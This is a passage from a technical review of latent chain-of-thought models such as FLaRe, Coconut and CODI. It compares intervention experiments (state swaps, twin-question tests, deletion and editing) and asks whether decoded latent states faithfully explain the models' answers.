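| Its own | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| The average code | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| None | 40.6 | 39.3 |
| Another question's | 5.9 | 21.6 |

FLaRe keeps most of its accuracy when it is given the average code, so it can solve many problems without any specific information in the code. But after the first stage, giving it the code from another question makes nearly all its answers wrong. The code therefore strongly influences answers that the model could often have found without it. After the second stage, the model more often answers correctly despite a wrong code, which suggests that it relies more on the question.

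### The twin test

Swapping codes between unrelated questions shows that a wrong code makes the model's answers worse, but not that the model reads a solution from the code. Ouali and colleagues' twin test checks whether it does by changing a single number in the question. In the spoons problem, if the set of 7 spoons costs 28 dollars instead of 21, the solution becomes 28/7 = 4 and 5\*4 = 20, and the answer changes from 15 to 20. The researchers run the model on the twin question and insert the latent states from that run into a run on the original question. An answer of 20 then follows the latent states, an answer of 15 follows the original question, and any other answer follows neither.

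The test uses 824 pairs, each consisting of a GSM8K test question and a twin with one number changed. That number appears once in the question and is used in only one step of the solution, and every result remains a whole number. The new number and the new answer never appear in the original solution, so the model can't produce the twin's answer by copying from it. FLaRe generates the codes for a question and its twin from the same noise. All the models start from the one-billion-parameter Llama, and the figures are percentages.

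| Model | Follows the inserted reasoning, all pairs | Follows, pairs solved beforehand | Keeps to the question, all pairs | Neither, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 97.2 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 39.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 | 51.6 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 37.3 | 76.1 | 15.0 | 47.7 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 68.4 | 19.8 | 48.4 |
| PCCoT | 27.7 | 62.3 | 20.8 | 51.6 |
| Coconut | 7.3 | 19.2 | 29.5 | 63.2 |

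The 97% for explicit CoT is a ceiling rather than a comparable score, because the CoT model receives the twin's correct solution, recomputed from the reference steps, whereas a latent model receives whatever it generated for the twin. If FLaRe's code for the twin encodes a mistake, following it can't lead to 20. FLaRe also gets the twin wrong without intervention in 98% of the "neither" cases after stage 1 and 96% after stage 2. A matched test could use FLaRe's encoder to turn the twin's correct equations into a code.

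#### Counting only the pairs solved beforehand

The column for pairs solved beforehand includes only pairs where the model solves both versions without any insertion. This removes most of the faulty latent states, and FLaRe's rate rises to 91% and 76%. For problems a model can solve, this column better measures whether the latent states determine the answer.

The restriction also changes which problems count. The restricted set can't contain more pairs that follow than the full set does, so FLaRe's set after stage 1 contains at most 0.397/0.914, or 43%, of the 824 pairs. The same calculation gives at most 49% for FLaRe after stage 2, 46% for CODI and 38% for Coconut. Every latent model therefore loses more than half of the pairs, and those that remain are probably the easier ones. Each model also has its own restricted set, so FLaRe's 91% and CODI's 68% are measured on different sets of problems.

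A correct answer to the twin also doesn't guarantee that the latent states held the solution. A model might have found 20 from the twin's question, in which case its latent states contained no solution to transfer. Coconut's 19% suggests that this happens often. FLaRe's drop from 91% to 76% fits the replacement results, since its second training stage raises accuracy but makes the answer depend less on the code.

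### Coconut and CODI against matched controls

Aswal and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with models that lack part of the usual design. They trained GPT-2 small, which is much smaller than the Llama above, separately on GSM8K and on the ProsQA logic puzzles. One control, pause-as-thought, follows Coconut's training stages but uses learned tokens at the latent positions, so no state feeds back into the next input. Another is Coconut trained on examples from a different stage 30% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent with the latent states and after deleting them.

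| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, deleted | GSM8K | GSM8K, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut and CODI can solve the logic puzzles without their latent states. On arithmetic, deleting the latent states lowers accuracy by 28 points for Coconut and 16 for CODI, but raises it by 8 points for the mixed-stage Coconut. That model's training probably included examples with all the steps written out, so without latent states it may write out its reasoning. Its accuracy of 39.1% is close to the explicit CoT model's 41.9%. Deletion can therefore switch a model to another way of solving the problem, in which case the change in accuracy is weak evidence of what the latent states were doing.

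Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing to study the states while they are in place. They recorded the model's activations on one question, ran it on a second question with a different answer, and restored the recorded activations at chosen positions. They measured how far the output moved back towards the first question's answer. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent positions together produced the strongest recovery in Coconut and CODI, while restoring a single position produced little. On the logic puzzles, restoring the latent positions produced no recovery, but restoring the question's positions produced a great deal.

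Even there, the latent states could influence the answer. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each state to which the loss was most sensitive and amplified them. In Coconut and the pause model, strongly amplifying these directions changed more answers than amplifying random ones. They conclude that the use of latent states is a matter of degree. But they amplified by factors of up to 100, far outside normal operation, so the experiment shows that the states can affect the answer, not that they usually do. They acknowledge that such interventions can push a model into conditions it doesn't normally encounter, and that their models are small.

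### Editing states in larger models

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* argues that latent states are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. Its experiments use Coconut and CODI to train Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. A linear map could predict the hidden state at the end of a written step from the corresponding latent states, which shows that the two contain related information.

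The interventions give mixed support for the claim that the answer depends on the latent states. Rotating an early latent state towards a vector associated with an answer changed 21.5% of the model's answers. A single small step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely changed 24.1% of answers and raised the correct answer's log-probability by 1.02, which multiplies its probability by about 2.8.

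Deleting all the latent states changed only 10.7% of answers, and deleting all but the first changed 8.7%. The small overall effect and the two-percentage-point difference between the tests are weak support for the paper's claim that the early states are causally critical.

Inserting the whole latent sequence from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while inserting another problem's written reasoning changed 95%. The paper still describes the latent result as effective "plan transfer", because the output shifted towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If 48.3% is the share of cases in which the other problem's answer became more likely, random shifts would produce about 50%. The low rate of changed answers is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the answer depends only weakly on the latent states.

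Edits that improve accuracy are better evidence for the paper's view. One method moves the latent states towards the representations of written steps, without using the correct answer. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points for both Coconut and CODI, with all three base models and on all three arithmetic test sets. A gain of one point is only 13 problems on GSM8K, but the consistency of the gains suggests that the answers depend on the states to some extent. Another method, as the paper describes it, follows the gradient towards the correct answer. This can test whether the states influence the answer, but it can't be used on a new question whose answer is unknown.

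### Chess and the case for the weights

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) ran the same tests on Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning. The model was first trained to explain a chess position in five written sections and then give a move. Coconut-style training replaced the first two sections, on king safety and checks, with four latent states. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good moves and penalised illegal ones. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%.

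The following table gives the percentage of legal moves over 100 positions. The unmodified model scored 58% in these runs instead of 61%, which Kshirsagar attributes to small numerical differences between runs.

| Change to the four latent states | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 58 |
| Same average vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of normal length | 48 | 60 |
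| Deleted | 44 | 57 |
| Replaced by padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Set to zero | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the latent states with the average vector or with noise doesn't reduce performance, although neither replacement contains information about the board. The original states contain little either, since their cosine similarity across different boards is about 0.99. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests after reinforcement learning with 1,000 positions, deleting the states caused a small but statistically significant drop in performance, and the two replacements still caused none. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training and reinforcement learning improved the weights, and that the model doesn't get information about the position from its latent states.

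Zeroing the states made the network produce far fewer legal moves, probably because it had never learned to handle that input. A researcher who had run only this test might have reached the opposite conclusion, that the states were essential.

The result is convincing for this model, but it may not extend to models that write only an answer, because this one still writes three of the five sections after its latent states and can analyse the board there. The test also measures whether moves are legal, not whether they are good. The model picked the chess engine's preferred move 9% to 10% of the time at every stage, which Kshirsagar considers close to chance, so it had little skill in choosing moves that could have depended on the latent states. All the results come from one training run per stage.

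Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a latent-reasoning model for mathematics whose developers reached the opposite conclusion. On problems that Switch had solved with latent reasoning, zeroing the states reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them reduced it by 19.0 points, and replacing them with random vectors of normal length reduced it by 9.5 points. The order of severity is similar to that in chess, but here replacing the content does reduce accuracy. Because the test included only problems the model had already solved, changed answers could only lower its score.

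### Weighing the conflicting results

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the claim that latent states can influence an answer from the claim that a model normally needs the information in them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* makes a good case that latent states can influence answers, but its deletion results are weak evidence that the model needs their information. Kshirsagar shows that one model doesn't need board-specific content in its latent states, but didn't test whether targeted edits to those states could steer the model.

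The best evidence that models need their latent states comes from arithmetic. Deleting the latent states hurts Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 small, and FLaRe loses 8 to 12 points when an average code replaces its usual one. In the twin test, CODI still answers the original question on only 20% of pairs, although it normally solves 56% of GSM8K, so changing its latent states clearly affects its answers. Models may depend on latent states mainly for calculations they can't do in one pass, in which case larger models would need them less. The studies differ in task, model size, training and the amount of text written after the latent states, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

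### Reading a latent state as text

Wang and colleagues decode only one token from each of ReGuLaR's latent states, to determine when to stop. A user could instead list the language head's most likely tokens for a state, but the list wouldn't show their order in the reasoning. When one latent state replaces a whole solution, the list would mix together tokens from all its steps.

MarCos can produce more readable text because its speaking network writes a complete sentence from each thought. The final sentence also comes from a thought, so the answer can't bypass the latent states altogether, but it can bypass the earlier ones because every thinking step has access to the question. The sentence for the first thought could therefore be correct but have no bearing on the answer. When Liu and colleagues edited the random control vectors by hand in a synthetic task, later steps changed to match,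 so the model did build on its earlier thoughts in that task.

FLaRe's decoder writes out the equations without seeing the question. This safeguard matters because a decoder that could read the question might solve the problem itself and write a good solution whatever the code contained. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same safeguard in SELR, which trains one model both to reason in latent states and to translate them into text.

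Ouali and colleagues measured how often the decoded text contained every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. For the other latent models, they decoded each state as the language head's most likely token. Their second test used twin pairs in which the changed number alters an intermediate result, as when 3 becomes 4 in the spoons problem. They checked whether the decoded text showed the twin's values and whether the answer matched the twin's. The figures are percentages.

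| Model | All reference values in order | Shows the twin's values | Answer follows the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 46.0 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 48.6 | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| CODI | 38.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| Coconut | 19.1 | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| PCCoT | 7.8 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 |

FLaRe's decoded text contains all the reference values in order on about half of the questions. This may understate its performance, because a correct solution that uses different steps counts as a failure. The test is also stricter for FLaRe, which must show each number exactly, while the other models need only the number's first token. A model trained without reasoning and read at six inserted pauses scored 3.8%, so most of FLaRe's matches come from the latent states.

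#### Why a plausible decoding may not explain the answer

A latent state can hold a readable solution that the answer doesn't use. Coconut is the clearest example, since its states show the twin's values on 45% of pairs but its answer follows the twin on only 9%. By contrast, in about 60% of the cases where CODI's answer follows the twin, the decoded tokens don't show the values that produced that answer.

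FLaRe does better, since the decoded text contains the twin's values in more than 90% of the cases where the answer follows the twin. But in about 40% of all these pairs, the text contains the twin's values and the answer is not the twin's. Ouali and colleagues explain that the code usually goes wrong at a later step.

Results with different numbers of denoising steps also suggest that the direct answers and the decoded equations can diverge. After stage 1, FLaRe's direct accuracy is 55.3% with one step and stays there with more steps, while the accuracy of the decoded equations rises from 40.6% with one step to 61.3% with twenty. Ouali and colleagues point out that stage 1 trains the model to answer from rough one-step codes, so it can use codes that the decoder can't yet turn into a correct solution.

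Decoding intermediate results from a model's latent states doesn't establish that the model computed its answer by passing those results from one state to the next. Shen and colleagues decoded such results from CODI and took them as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the decoding, results from the pause-as-thought control, which has no feedback between latent states, matched the reference results more often than CODI's did.

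Decoded text is a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. If FLaRe's decoder outputs 21/7 = 4 and the model answers 15, the text can't be a full account of the reasoning. Even if the decoder outputs the correct equations, the model may have found 15 directly from the question. A stronger check would be to change the decoded solution to 21/7 = 4 and 5\*4 = 20, encode it again, and see whether the answer becomes 20. Written reasoning isn't always faithful either, as Aswal and colleagues note, but a person can at least read the same tokens that the model reads before it answers.

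### ReGuLaR, CoLaR and other untested models

Most of these tests concern deterministic models. For systems that sample their latent states, researchers have applied the twin test to FLaRe and edited MarCos's control vectors. None of the intervention studies described here includes ReGuLaR, CoLaR, LTF, LaDiR or NF-CoT. Wang and colleagues do not report deleting, swapping or editing ReGuLaR's trained latent states. Their ablations remove parts of the training objective, which changes the weights as well as the states.

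Researchers could run a twin test on ReGuLaR with little new tooling. They could draw latent states for the 28-dollar spoon question, insert the whole sequence into the 21-dollar question, and count how often the model answers 20. Because ReGuLaR samples its states, they should repeat this over many draws and, as a control, insert fresh draws for the 21-dollar question itself. The test matters particularly for ReGuLaR because its GSM8K accuracy is about the same as that of a Llama model trained to answer without reasoning.
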